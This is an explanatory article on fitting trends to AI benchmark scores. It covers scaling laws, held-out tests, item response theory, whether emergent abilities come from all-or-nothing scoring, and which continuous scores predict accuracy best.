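# How benchmark tasks and scoring decide whether AI capability trends can be fitted

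## What does it mean to fit a trend to benchmark scores?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers use to compare AI models. A grader marks each item separately, in the simplest case 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the benchmark's score is the average of the marks. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that the language model GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The score doesn't show which problems the model solved, and it depends partly on luck. On a benchmark of 100 items, a model with a 50% chance of getting each one right will typically score about 5 points above or below 50%.

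Fitting a trend means choosing a formula with a few adjustable numbers, setting those numbers so that the curve passes close to the measured scores, and then using the curve to predict scores that nobody has measured yet. The formula is called a scaling law when it predicts scores from model size, amount of data or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP).

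The largest training runs cost too much for trial and error, so developers tune on small models and want such curves to predict what will carry over to larger ones. Safety teams want to anticipate the scale at which larger models acquire dangerous capabilities, a use described in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026). Forecasters outside the companies mostly want to predict when a capability will arrive. They often have to fit scores against dates anyway, because developers tend not to disclose compute figures. OpenAI, for example, did not disclose them for GPT-4.

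### The power law for loss

The best-behaved scaling laws predict loss, which is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the correct text. A token (a word or piece of a word) to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum before averaging. A token at one tenth adds 2.30. Lower is better. The standard formula is

L = a·C^(−b) + c

where C is training compute and a, b and c are positive numbers that come out of the fit. The constant c is a floor that no amount of compute removes. The other term is the excess above the floor, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 10^(−b). With b = 0.05, for instance, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the excess, and halving the excess takes roughly a million times the compute. On a plot of log excess against log compute, the formula is a straight line with slope −b.

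To get the three numbers, a developer trains a ladder of small models with the same recipe, records the final loss of each, and uses a computer to find the a, b and c that leave the smallest errors. Some versions split compute into its parts. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early and influential paper, fitted loss as a sum of two power laws, one in model size and one in training steps, and found the fit was mediocre for runs with few steps. No theorem guarantees that loss will follow a power law, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, classes the power law as a local empirical model because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

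OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for treating loss as a measure of progress in its own right, using it to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. But van Adrichem and colleagues note that a lower loss does not reliably mean better performance on tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss is also unaffected by reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. For these reasons, people still want to predict benchmark scores.

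A score cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, which means its curve has to flatten at both ends. The usual choice is the logistic curve,

score = σ(α + β·log C), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

which starts out nearly flat, climbs fastest at 50% and levels off again near 100%. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, trace its use to earlier attempts at extrapolating benchmark results. On multiple-choice items the curve needs a floor for guessing, g, which is 25% with four options, and the formula becomes g + (1 − g)·σ(α + β·log C). An alternative is the two-stage fit, which predicts loss from compute and then the score from loss. For the second step, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) offers a simple rule: average error falls exponentially as loss falls.

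### Compute on the axis, or the calendar

A trend fitted against compute predicts how a model would score if its developer used ten times as much compute with the same training recipe. If scores are fitted against release date instead, the trend predicts the score of the best model in some future month, regardless of how its developer achieved it.

Using the same recipe matters because model families (sets of models that one developer trained alike at several sizes) differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. Ruan and colleagues therefore give each family its own slope and intercept. As a result, a compute fit often rests on three to five models, and its predictions hold for that family's way of scaling up. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how much recipes have improved. They trained small models on combinations of public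 datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The experiment was small and its scores noisy, but gains of that size would make a single compute curve badly misleading if it included both a 2019 model and a 2025 model.

A trend fitted to release dates reflects all the causes of progress without requiring anyone to measure them. This makes it convenient for outsiders, but the slope holds only while the mix of causes stays the same. Pachocki's post included loss figures for 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. For the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted these figures against release date in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about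 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extending the earlier trend would have underestimated the later yearly fall by a factor of about seven.

People disagree about why the line bent. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the delayed scale-up and the accumulated research then arrived together. gw offers this as the hypothesis to beat, without claiming to have established it.

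Benchmark results have the same problem. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score to date on an index that combines many benchmarks, and puts a break in April 2024, after which growth was almost twice as fast. A companion analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, lists several changes that came within the same few months: more compute used when answering, heavier reinforcement learning, and models that write out their reasoning. One of the four metrics in that analysis showed no break. A November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, splits the index by company and reports that OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, each by a factor of about two. If that is right, the industry's trend line partly reflects which company was in the lead at the time.

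### Held-out tests

A formula with enough adjustable numbers can pass close to almost any handful of points. The proper check is a held-out test, which fits the trend to scores from smaller or earlier models and compares its prediction with scores from larger or later models left out of the fit.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss by fitting a power law to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. It made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without looking at partial results, and came very close. Committing to a number in advance stops anyone from trying several formulas and keeping the one that worked. The makers of Delphi, an open series of language models, also registered their forecast beforehand. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast came within 0.2% of the largest model's final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run itself. Both forecasts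 were of loss, and predictions of benchmark scores have been less consistently accurate.

Some held-out tests are easier than others. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026), a study of models that search document collections, states that a close fit to the observed runs does not by itself establish that a law can predict. Its researchers had five model sizes and seven data budgets. They removed one size at a time, then one budget at a time, refitted the law and predicted the missing results. The average error was 2.77% when they removed whole data budgets. This is low, but most of this test is interpolation, because five of the seven budgets lie between others that stayed in the fit. Predicting past the largest run is harder, and the study also reports useful accuracy when it extrapolates from smaller configurations to larger ones.

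Forecasts become less certain further from the pilot runs. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows with synthetic data that uncertainty about the exponent b widens the forecast band as the logarithm of that distance grows, and that having to estimate the loss floor widens it more. For example, take the loss curves L = 2·C^(−0.1) + 1, which has a floor of 1, and L = 3·C^(−0.0613), which has no floor, where C is compute in multiples of the smallest run. At 1, 10 and 100 times the smallest run, the two curves differ by at most 0.02, but at a million times, the first gives a loss of 1.50 and the second 1.29.

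Floor estimates have been unreliable in practice. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) fitted separate laws to independent samples of 128 training runs, with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed near the data and extrapolated well across one order of magnitude, but diverged further out because the estimated floor varied greatly from sample to sample. In *Predict before you train* (2026), which applies scaling laws to particle physics models, 136 fitted points were not enough to determine the floor precisely. The paper extrapolated with a near-zero floor but did not treat that value as the true one, which was known to be above zero.

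### Ability and difficulty

A benchmark score mixes up how capable the model is with how hard the items are. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, separates the two. It gives each model a latent ability θ, a number that nobody observes directly, and each item a difficulty z. In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model,

P(correct) = σ(θ − z).

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% if the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty and 95% if it is three units above. It falls to 27% at one unit below and 5% at three units below. The chance depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Researchers estimate abilities and difficulties by collecting right and wrong answers from many models on many items,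 then searching for the values that make those answers most probable.

The benchmark's expected score is then the average of the item curves:

expected score = (1/N)·Σ σ(θ − z_j), summed over the N items.

This helps with trends only if ability changes with compute in some simple way. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) found that ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Their data covered 6,612 checkpoints (saved states of models during training) and 37,682 items from ten benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern using ability measures extracted by another statistical method. Within each model family, log compute accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the main measure.

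A single ability number is still a strong assumption. A common extension, the two-parameter model, lets some items separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. But as *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains, the model with the higher ability still has the higher predicted chance of success on every item, so the extension cannot represent a model that is better than another at law but worse at code. The assumption has a testable consequence. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) proves that under the Rasch model every pair of items must correlate positively across models, and it treats an item that breaks this pattern as probably faulty.

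Item response theory also gives the logistic trend curve a meaning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes the formula for a single multiple-choice item, including its guessing floor, replaces ability with the logarithm of model size, and uses the result to predict the score on a whole set of items. This in effect treats the set as one large item, which, under the Rasch model, is exactly right only if all the items are equally difficult.

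### A narrow benchmark and a wide one

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that ability θ rises by one unit for each tenfold increase in compute. Every item on the narrow benchmark has difficulty 3, so its expected score is σ(θ − 3). The wide benchmark spreads its items evenly from −3 to 9, so its average difficulty is also 3. Averaging over that range gives an expected score of (1/12)·ln[(1 + e^(θ+3))/(1 + e^(θ−9))].

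| Ability θ | Compute, relative to the first model | Narrow benchmark | Wide benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 25% |
| 1 | 10 | 12% | 33% |
| 2 | 100 | 27% | 42% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 95% | 75% |

Both columns show the same models, whose ability grows at a constant rate. On the wide benchmark, the score rises about 8 points per tenfold increase in compute. On the narrow one, it rises 7, then 15, then 23 points, and the gains later shrink as the score nears its ceiling (saturation). Someone who saw only the narrow column might well conclude that progress had sped up sharply around the third model. All-or-nothing grading can separately produce jumps that look sudden.

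A straight line fitted to the first three rows can be tested against the last two. On the wide benchmark, the line fitted to the unrounded scores forecasts 50% and 74%, which is almost exactly right. On the narrow benchmark, it forecasts 37% and 70%, but the true scores are 50% and 95%. An exponential curve fits the first three narrow scores much better, passing within half a point of each. But it forecasts 65% at ability 3 and 155% at ability 4, where the true score is 73%.

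A logistic curve would have predicted the narrow benchmark's scores correctly, because a logistic curve generated them. But a forecaster with only the three scores has no good way to know this. With 100 items, random sampling typically shifts a score of 12% by about 3 points, several times the gap between the exponential curve and the data. A forecaster who knew how difficult the items were could tell which curve to use, and Truong and colleagues base their forecasts on this information. They have to estimate the difficulties from earlier models' answers, so their method is limited to benchmarks that have been around for a while.

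## Why can all-or-nothing scoring make steady progress look sudden?

By 2022, several research groups had noticed benchmark scores that stayed flat over a long range of model sizes and then climbed steeply. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* and called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores for such an ability stay near random guessing up to some scale and then rise well above it. The smaller models' trend was flat, so extending it would not have predicted the rise.

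One example was simple arithmetic (adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, and multiplying two-digit ones). OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters, which was trained with about 2·10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23 FLOP to rise above that level. Another example was MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Models from three families did no better than guessing when trained with around 10^22 FLOP, but did far better with 3 to 5·10^23.

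A flat curve can also mislead people about why models fail. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when shown one example. GPT-3's developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, but Google's PaLM later beat chance at 2.5·10^24 FLOP of training compute without the architectural change they had suggested. The scale at which an ability appears also varies between models. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA and GPT-3 models two to three times its size did not.

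Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring partly explained why progress looked sudden, since a grader that gives no partial credit can hide gradual improvement. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo modeled this effect mathematically and tested the model in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023).

### The arithmetic of exact match

Exact match gives 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise. It is a thresholded metric: full credit above some standard, none below it. Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Multiplying the L probabilities gives

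P(exact match) = p^L.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens, all of which must be correct to score, and the model gets each one right independently with probability p. The expected score is about 0.1% when p = 0.5, 35% when p = 0.9 and 90% when p = 0.99. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds less than one correct token per answer on average but raises the score by 55 percentage points.

The loss on a token is ℓ = −ln p, so the formula can also be written as e^(−Lℓ). In the made-up example below, answers are ten tokens long and the loss per answer token halves with every tenfold increase in compute. That is much faster than loss falls in typical scaling laws for general text, but it keeps the table short.

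| Compute, relative to the first model | Loss per token | Correct tokens out of 10 | Exact match | Chance of no correct answer on 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.00001% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 0.03% | 97% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 6.7 | 1.8% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 8.2 | 14% | under 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 61% | under 0.1% |

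The exact-match score barely changes over the first hundredfold increase in compute, then rises by 12, 23 and 23 or 24 points. The correct-token score, by contrast, rises fastest at the start and slows throughout. The formula has no discontinuity, and the logarithm of exact match is −Lℓ, so exact match plotted on a logarithmic axis is as smooth as the loss.

Multiple-choice grading usually gives a score of 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option, so raising that option's probability from 0.24 to 0.26 can turn a 0 into a 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* expresses the general case of threshold scoring as A = P(Z > τ), where Z is a continuous score that varies between attempts and τ is the threshold for success.

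The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. If, for example, her jumps have a standard deviation of 5 cm, she clears the hurdle 2% of the time when she averages 90 cm, 50% at 100 cm and 98% at 110 cm. Her average jump may have risen by the same amount every week.

### Success rates too small to measure

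If a model's true success rate is below 1/N, a benchmark of N items will score it either at zero or too high. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will score zero on 100 items about 90% of the time. The benchmark would need roughly 3,000 items to have a 95% chance of recording even one success. In the table above, the second model would almost certainly look incapable of the task, even though its loss is half the first model's.

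Small improvements are harder to spot on multiple-choice tests because guessing also produces correct answers. The logical arguments task, one of those on which Wei and colleagues reported emergence, has only 32 items. On a test that short, a model that guesses will typically score 7 to 9 percentage points above or below chance, depending on the number of options. That variation would hide a small real improvement.

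### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they scored the answers by exact match, performance jumped suddenly with model size on problems whose answers had four or five digits. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one, and performance improved gradually with model size. Since the answers had not changed, the metric must have made the difference between a sudden jump and gradual improvement.

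They also generated more test problems and kept exact-match scoring. All the models performed above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts. This is good evidence for both mechanisms in arithmetic, though four models are too few to show in much detail how smooth the curve is.

They also examined BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tasks. Using a numerical emergence score, they found possible jumps under at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics. In a separate list of emergent tasks labelled by hand, exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92% of the cases. This suggests that these two metrics may help create the apparent jumps, but their share would also be high if they were the most common metrics.

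The numerical emergence score can miss a jump. It divides the full range of a model family's results by the median step between neighbouring sizes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5, which is below the cutoff Schaeffer and colleagues used, although most people would call the last step a jump. But about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families give tens of thousands of possible combinations, and some will show a jump by chance.

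Schaeffer and colleagues also produced sudden jumps in tasks where none had been reported. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly at a certain size. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a set correctly. The choice of metric alone can therefore create a jump, but these experiments don't show that it created any particular published jump, and the researchers said explicitly that they were not ruling out real emergent abilities.

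### Where independence fails

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens do not succeed or fail independently. For a single item, multiplying is still valid if each factor is the chance of getting a token right given that all the earlier ones were right. The error comes from replacing these factors with one average p. Suppose a model always gets every token right on half the items and has p = 0.8 on the rest. The average is 0.9, which predicts 35% exact match on ten-token answers, but the true figure is 55%.

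Errors also tend to cluster. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of long reasoning traces, found an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a mistake. Under all-or-nothing grading, the higher rate after a mistake doesn't lower the score, because the first mistake already fails the item. If those two rates held throughout a 20-step trace, the model would finish without an error about 53% of the time. A model with independent errors and the same average error rate would do so 51% of the time.

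A larger problem is that p, the accuracy per step, can fall as a task goes on. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a dictionary that matched words to numbers and had them keep a running total, one word per turn. If steps were independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step should reach 69 steps before its chance of a flawless run drops to 50%. Qwen3-32B, an open model answering without intermediate reasoning, was nearly perfect on the first step but fell below 50% within 15 turns.

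The researchers then edited the earlier turns to control how many mistakes they contained. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the earlier turns had no errors, and it fell further as the researchers inserted more. The inserted errors also reduced accuracy in larger models, but not in models that reason before answering.

Assuming independence can also make forecasts too pessimistic. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on chains of dependent calls to software interfaces. Independent failures would imply a pass rate of 41.4% on 20-step chains, but the agents passed 74.4%. Some of the gap comes from grading, since a chain can pass without repeating every intermediate check, and *APIFlow-Bench* attributes the rest to real competence. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independent compounding as a useful baseline that evidence has not confirmed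 as a law, which seems right. The formula explains why a curve can bend sharply, but an average p is not enough to predict where.

### Jumps that remain under partial credit

Wei and colleagues had tried other metrics on three BIG-Bench tasks where models write out an answer. These metrics, including BLEU and ROUGE, give partial credit for text that overlaps with a reference answer, but the scores still jumped. However, metrics that give partial credit can still change abruptly. BLEU multiplies the overlap scores for single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences, so a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, both BLEU and ROUGE responded sharply to small changes in the error rate per token. This weakens the evidence from Wei and colleagues but does not refute it, because they also used BLEURT, which the simulations did not cover.

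Their loss measurements are more informative. On all six BIG-Bench tasks they examined, loss on the correct answers was already improving while the ordinary score was still near chance, which supports the mirage argument. However, on the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve also bent sharply at about the scale where the score began to rise quickly, and exact-match scoring cannot cause a bend in the loss. In a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei argues that the bend on one of these tasks, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, would have been hard to predict.

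### A threshold in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and plotted their scores on 12 benchmarks against pretraining loss. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese translation of GSM8K, and the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. Models of different sizes followed the same curve.

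The turning point remained when the researchers repeated the analysis on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, which change with every small change in the model's probabilities. One was the probability of the correct option. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the true values (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so a lower score is better.

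The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not progress on the task. On a four-option test where each letter is correct equally often, a model that puts all its probability on option A for every question has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model has learned anything about the questions, so a drop from 1.5 to 0.75 shows only that the model is no longer overconfident.

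One of the main pieces of evidence that scoring can create sudden jumps comes from Schaeffer and colleagues. They took four BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice grading and found that the jump disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues then worked out the guessing baseline for each task. They had to assume that the published scores were divided by the number of options, because one score looked too low otherwise. If that assumption is right, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing, and the smooth improvement among the smaller models only brought them closer to the guessing baseline.

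Even so, Du and colleagues found a bend, with scores rising gradually once loss fell below the threshold of 2.2. Someone who knew the threshold could use an ordinary scaling law for loss to estimate how large a model must be to cross it, but someone who had only models with a loss above 2.2 would see no upward trend in scores to extrapolate. The threshold value also depends on their training text and tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so it does not carry over to other developers' models.

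Learning the answer format could explain part of the MMLU result. To do well, a model must know the subject and also understand that it should reply with the letter of an option. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, attribute the benchmark's sudden gains to learning this format. If the correct option is C, a model that knows the answer but has not connected it to that letter will look like it is guessing, whether it is scored by accuracy or by the probability it gives to C.

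Abilities can also improve at different times while the overall loss falls smoothly. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) compares the log-probabilities of a grammatical sentence and a matched ungrammatical one. For most grammatical phenomena, the difference between the two, a continuous measure, rose during the same stretch of training as accuracy did, and that stretch varied from one phenomenon to another. The training loss averages over all of them, so it doesn't indicate when a model will learn any particular rule.

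### The same recipe, two outcomes

Scaling plots normally show one training run at each model size. Zhao and colleagues ran many at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they used 200 seeds at each size to train small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two groups. Some runs had learned a procedure that carried over to the longer numbers, and others failed on most of the test problems.

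As the models grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. But the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success, and results from single runs could do the same. A researcher who used one seed per size might get failure, failure, success and report a threshold, while another using different seeds would find the threshold at a different size or get a fairly straight line. The distribution itself had one real break, at a minimum size below which no run succeeded. Most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes.

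To check whether exact match was causing the split, the researchers replaced it with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, averaged over the test problems. The two groups remained. In their other experiments, the groups also appeared in ordinary loss on the answers, which is arguably less like exact match than a worst-token score is.

In one experiment, researchers reset the final layers of a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters 80 times and retrained it on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. One group of runs reached near 0% accuracy and the other 25% or more. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the losses formed a single cluster (p < 0.001). The lower group had failed to learn the answer format, so this split is little evidence of a difference in knowledge. In a grammar experiment with small models trained from scratch, though, most six-layer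 models learned the correct rule for forming English questions, while some consistently applied a wrong one.

All of these models were small or only partly retrained, because nobody can afford 80 full training runs of a frontier model. If large models behave the same way, a forecast needs to include both the probability that a training run produces the ability and the model's score if it does.

### When partial credit is beside the point

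Changing the metric removes a jump when the model was already getting closer to the right answer but the old score didn't measure that progress, and GPT-3's arithmetic is the clearest example. The jump remains when the probability the model gives the right answer stays at chance for a long time, as on Du and colleagues' version of MMLU, or when one training run produces a working procedure and the next does not. For many of the abilities on the 2022 list, no one has run the tests that would tell these cases apart.

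Even where a smoother metric works, it may measure something nobody wants. In Wei's example, a user asks for 15 + 23 and wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and of little use. In a calculation or a computer program, one wrong step can make everything after it worthless. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric depends on what people value, and that human judgment may have thresholds too.

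The smooth metric can also understate progress. Under the independence formula used by Sinha and colleagues, a seemingly negligible rise in accuracy per step, from 99% to 99.5%, doubles the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of finishing, from 69 steps to 138.

A smooth substitute is still useful to a forecaster if it predicts the score that matters. Wei, writing in 2023, had seen no substantial evidence that it could. This is difficult partly because people often don't know how to break a task into parts before a model has solved it, as Windows on Theory points out. Converting back to exact match also magnifies errors. Suppose a trend predicts a per-token accuracy of 0.95 and the next model reaches 0.97. For a ten-token answer, the exact-match forecast is 60% and the result is 74%. For a hundred tokens, the forecast is 0.6% and the result is 4.8%, about eight times as high.

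## Do continuous scores predict better than accuracy?

Since 2023, several groups have tested whether a smooth score can predict the score people care about, mostly with small models and multiple-choice questions. In these tests, smooth scores worked well for picking the better of two training datasets, but were less dependable for predicting how high a model's accuracy will be. Nobody has yet established a smooth score for tasks with many acceptable answers.

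### From log-probability to a grade

A multiple-choice grade can be calculated from the probabilities that the model gives to the text of each option. The calculation starts with the log-probability of the correct answer, log p_c. Exponentiating it gives p_c, the answer's probability among all the texts the model could have produced. Dividing by the total for the k listed options gives the normalised probability:

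q_c = p_c / (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_k).

The grade is 1 if q_c is higher than the normalised probability of every wrong option, and 0 otherwise.

In the made-up example below, an item has four options, and the correct answer's probability triples with every tenfold increase in compute. One tempting wrong answer also becomes more probable. The other two wrong answers stay at 1% each.

| Compute | log p_c | p_c | Tempting wrong answer | Normalised probability | Brier score | Grade |
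|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.91 | 2% | 4% | 25% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 10 | −2.81 | 6% | 16% | 25% | 1.01 | 0 |
| 100 | −1.71 | 18% | 30% | 36% | 0.77 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −0.62 | 54% | 34% | 60% | 0.30 | 1 |

The log-probability rises in a straight line, but the grade stays at 0 while p_c rises from 2% to 18%. Between the first two models, the normalised probability stays the same and the Brier score (where lower is better) gets worse, because the wrong answer gained probability faster than the right one.

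A forecaster who had only the first three models could extrapolate p_c to 54%. No other answer could then exceed 46%, so the grade would have to be 1. But suppose the forecast were 40%. If the model spread the other 60% evenly over the three wrong answers, it would get the item right, and if it put all 60% on one of them, it would get it wrong. This example comes from Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*

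To measure how much each step of the calculation weakens the relation with compute, they calculated how closely each item's score followed training compute for five model families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of items had a rank correlation with compute above 0.75 when the score was log p_c. Converting log p_c to p_c made no difference, since it leaves the models in the same order. Normalising cut the share to about 40%. Switching from there to the Brier score changed little, and switching to 0-or-1 grades weakened the relation further. The same ordering of scores held in more than 80% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic that they checked.

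On ARC Challenge, much of the predictability is lost when the wrong answer choices enter the calculation, before scores are rounded to 0 or 1. This is why switching to the Brier score, which is continuous, does not restore predictability.

Averaging over a whole benchmark does not fully solve the problem either. If p_c is 40% on every item, accuracy could be 100% or 0%, depending on how the model divides the remaining 60% among the wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that fluctuations in the probabilities of wrong answers do not average out. This conclusion seems a little too strong, because fluctuations that are independent from item to item should partly cancel. Forecasts of a benchmark's total score may therefore be less affected than the item-by-item correlations suggest.

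In principle, a forecaster could fit a separate trend to the probability of each wrong answer. Probability on wrong answers tends to rise with p_c as compute grows, but at any given p_c it varied by several orders of magnitude. The study did not test such forecasts on held-out models, and several of its model families each consisted of checkpoints from a single training run.

### The main continuous scores

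The table gives the formula for one item, and a benchmark's score is the average over items. In the Brier score, y_i is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others.

| Score | Formula | Affected by wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per byte | −log₂ p_c / (length of the answer in bytes) | No |
| Correct-choice probability | p_c | No |
| Total probability | p_1 + … + p_k | Yes, rises with them |
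| Normalised probability | q_c = p_c / (p_1 + … + p_k) | Yes |
| Margin | p_c − (highest wrong p) | Yes |
| Brier score | Σ (y_i − q_i)² | Yes |
| Accuracy | 1 if p_c is the highest, otherwise 0 | Yes |

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) recommends bits per byte, which is the loss on the correct answer, in bits, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Long answers have low probabilities because they contain more tokens, and dividing by length makes them comparable with short ones. For example, "photosynthesis" is 14 bytes long. If a model gives it a probability of 2%, the loss is 5.6 bits, or 0.40 bits per byte, compared with 0.18 bits per byte for a model that gives it 18%.

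### Choosing training data with small models

A developer deciding between two training datasets can train a small model on each and keep the dataset whose model scores higher. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how often this leads to the right choice in *DataDecide*. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. They counted a dataset as the better of a pair if its billion-parameter models had the higher accuracy, usually averaged over ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs in which the small models trained on the better dataset also score higher, so flipping a coin would get 50%.

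Comparing models with 150 million parameters by accuracy gave the right choice about 80% of the time. Correct-choice probability and total probability did at least as well as any other score at most small sizes, and they helped on five of the ten benchmarks. Normalised probability and margin are also continuous, but they mostly behaved like accuracy. This fits the finding about wrong answers, since a continuous score that depends on them gains little.

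But once the small runs used more than about a tenth of the target's compute, accuracy and the scores that behaved like it tended to predict better than the two raw probabilities, whose predictions sometimes got worse. This is plausibly because a very small model's accuracy is mostly noise, while a larger model's accuracy reflects which wrong answers it still gives high probability, and p_c alone leaves that out.

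Total probability predicts surprisingly well, given that a model can raise it by assigning more probability to wrong answers. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it may show whether the training data covered the subject at all.

On two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, the accuracy of small models was nearly useless for choosing data, but using their correct-choice probability raised decision accuracy to about 80%. On two mathematics benchmarks, no small-model score helped much in predicting which billion-parameter model would be more accurate. Decision accuracy exceeded 80% when the goal was instead to predict which billion-parameter model would have the higher correct-choice probability. Billion-parameter models may solve so few of these problems that ranking them by accuracy is mostly noise.

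In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman and colleagues compared bits per byte with the usual score on 30 benchmarks and found that bits per byte gave better decision accuracy on 90% of them. On Minerva MATH, it raised decision accuracy from 51% to 90%. But their definition of decision accuracy applies the same score to the small and the large models. The Minerva MATH result therefore shows that bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in large ones, not that it predicts their usual score.

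They attribute the improvement to a higher signal-to-noise ratio, which is the spread of scores across models divided by the variation between the last few checkpoints of a single run. On Minerva MATH, the ratio rose from 1.9 to 88.6.

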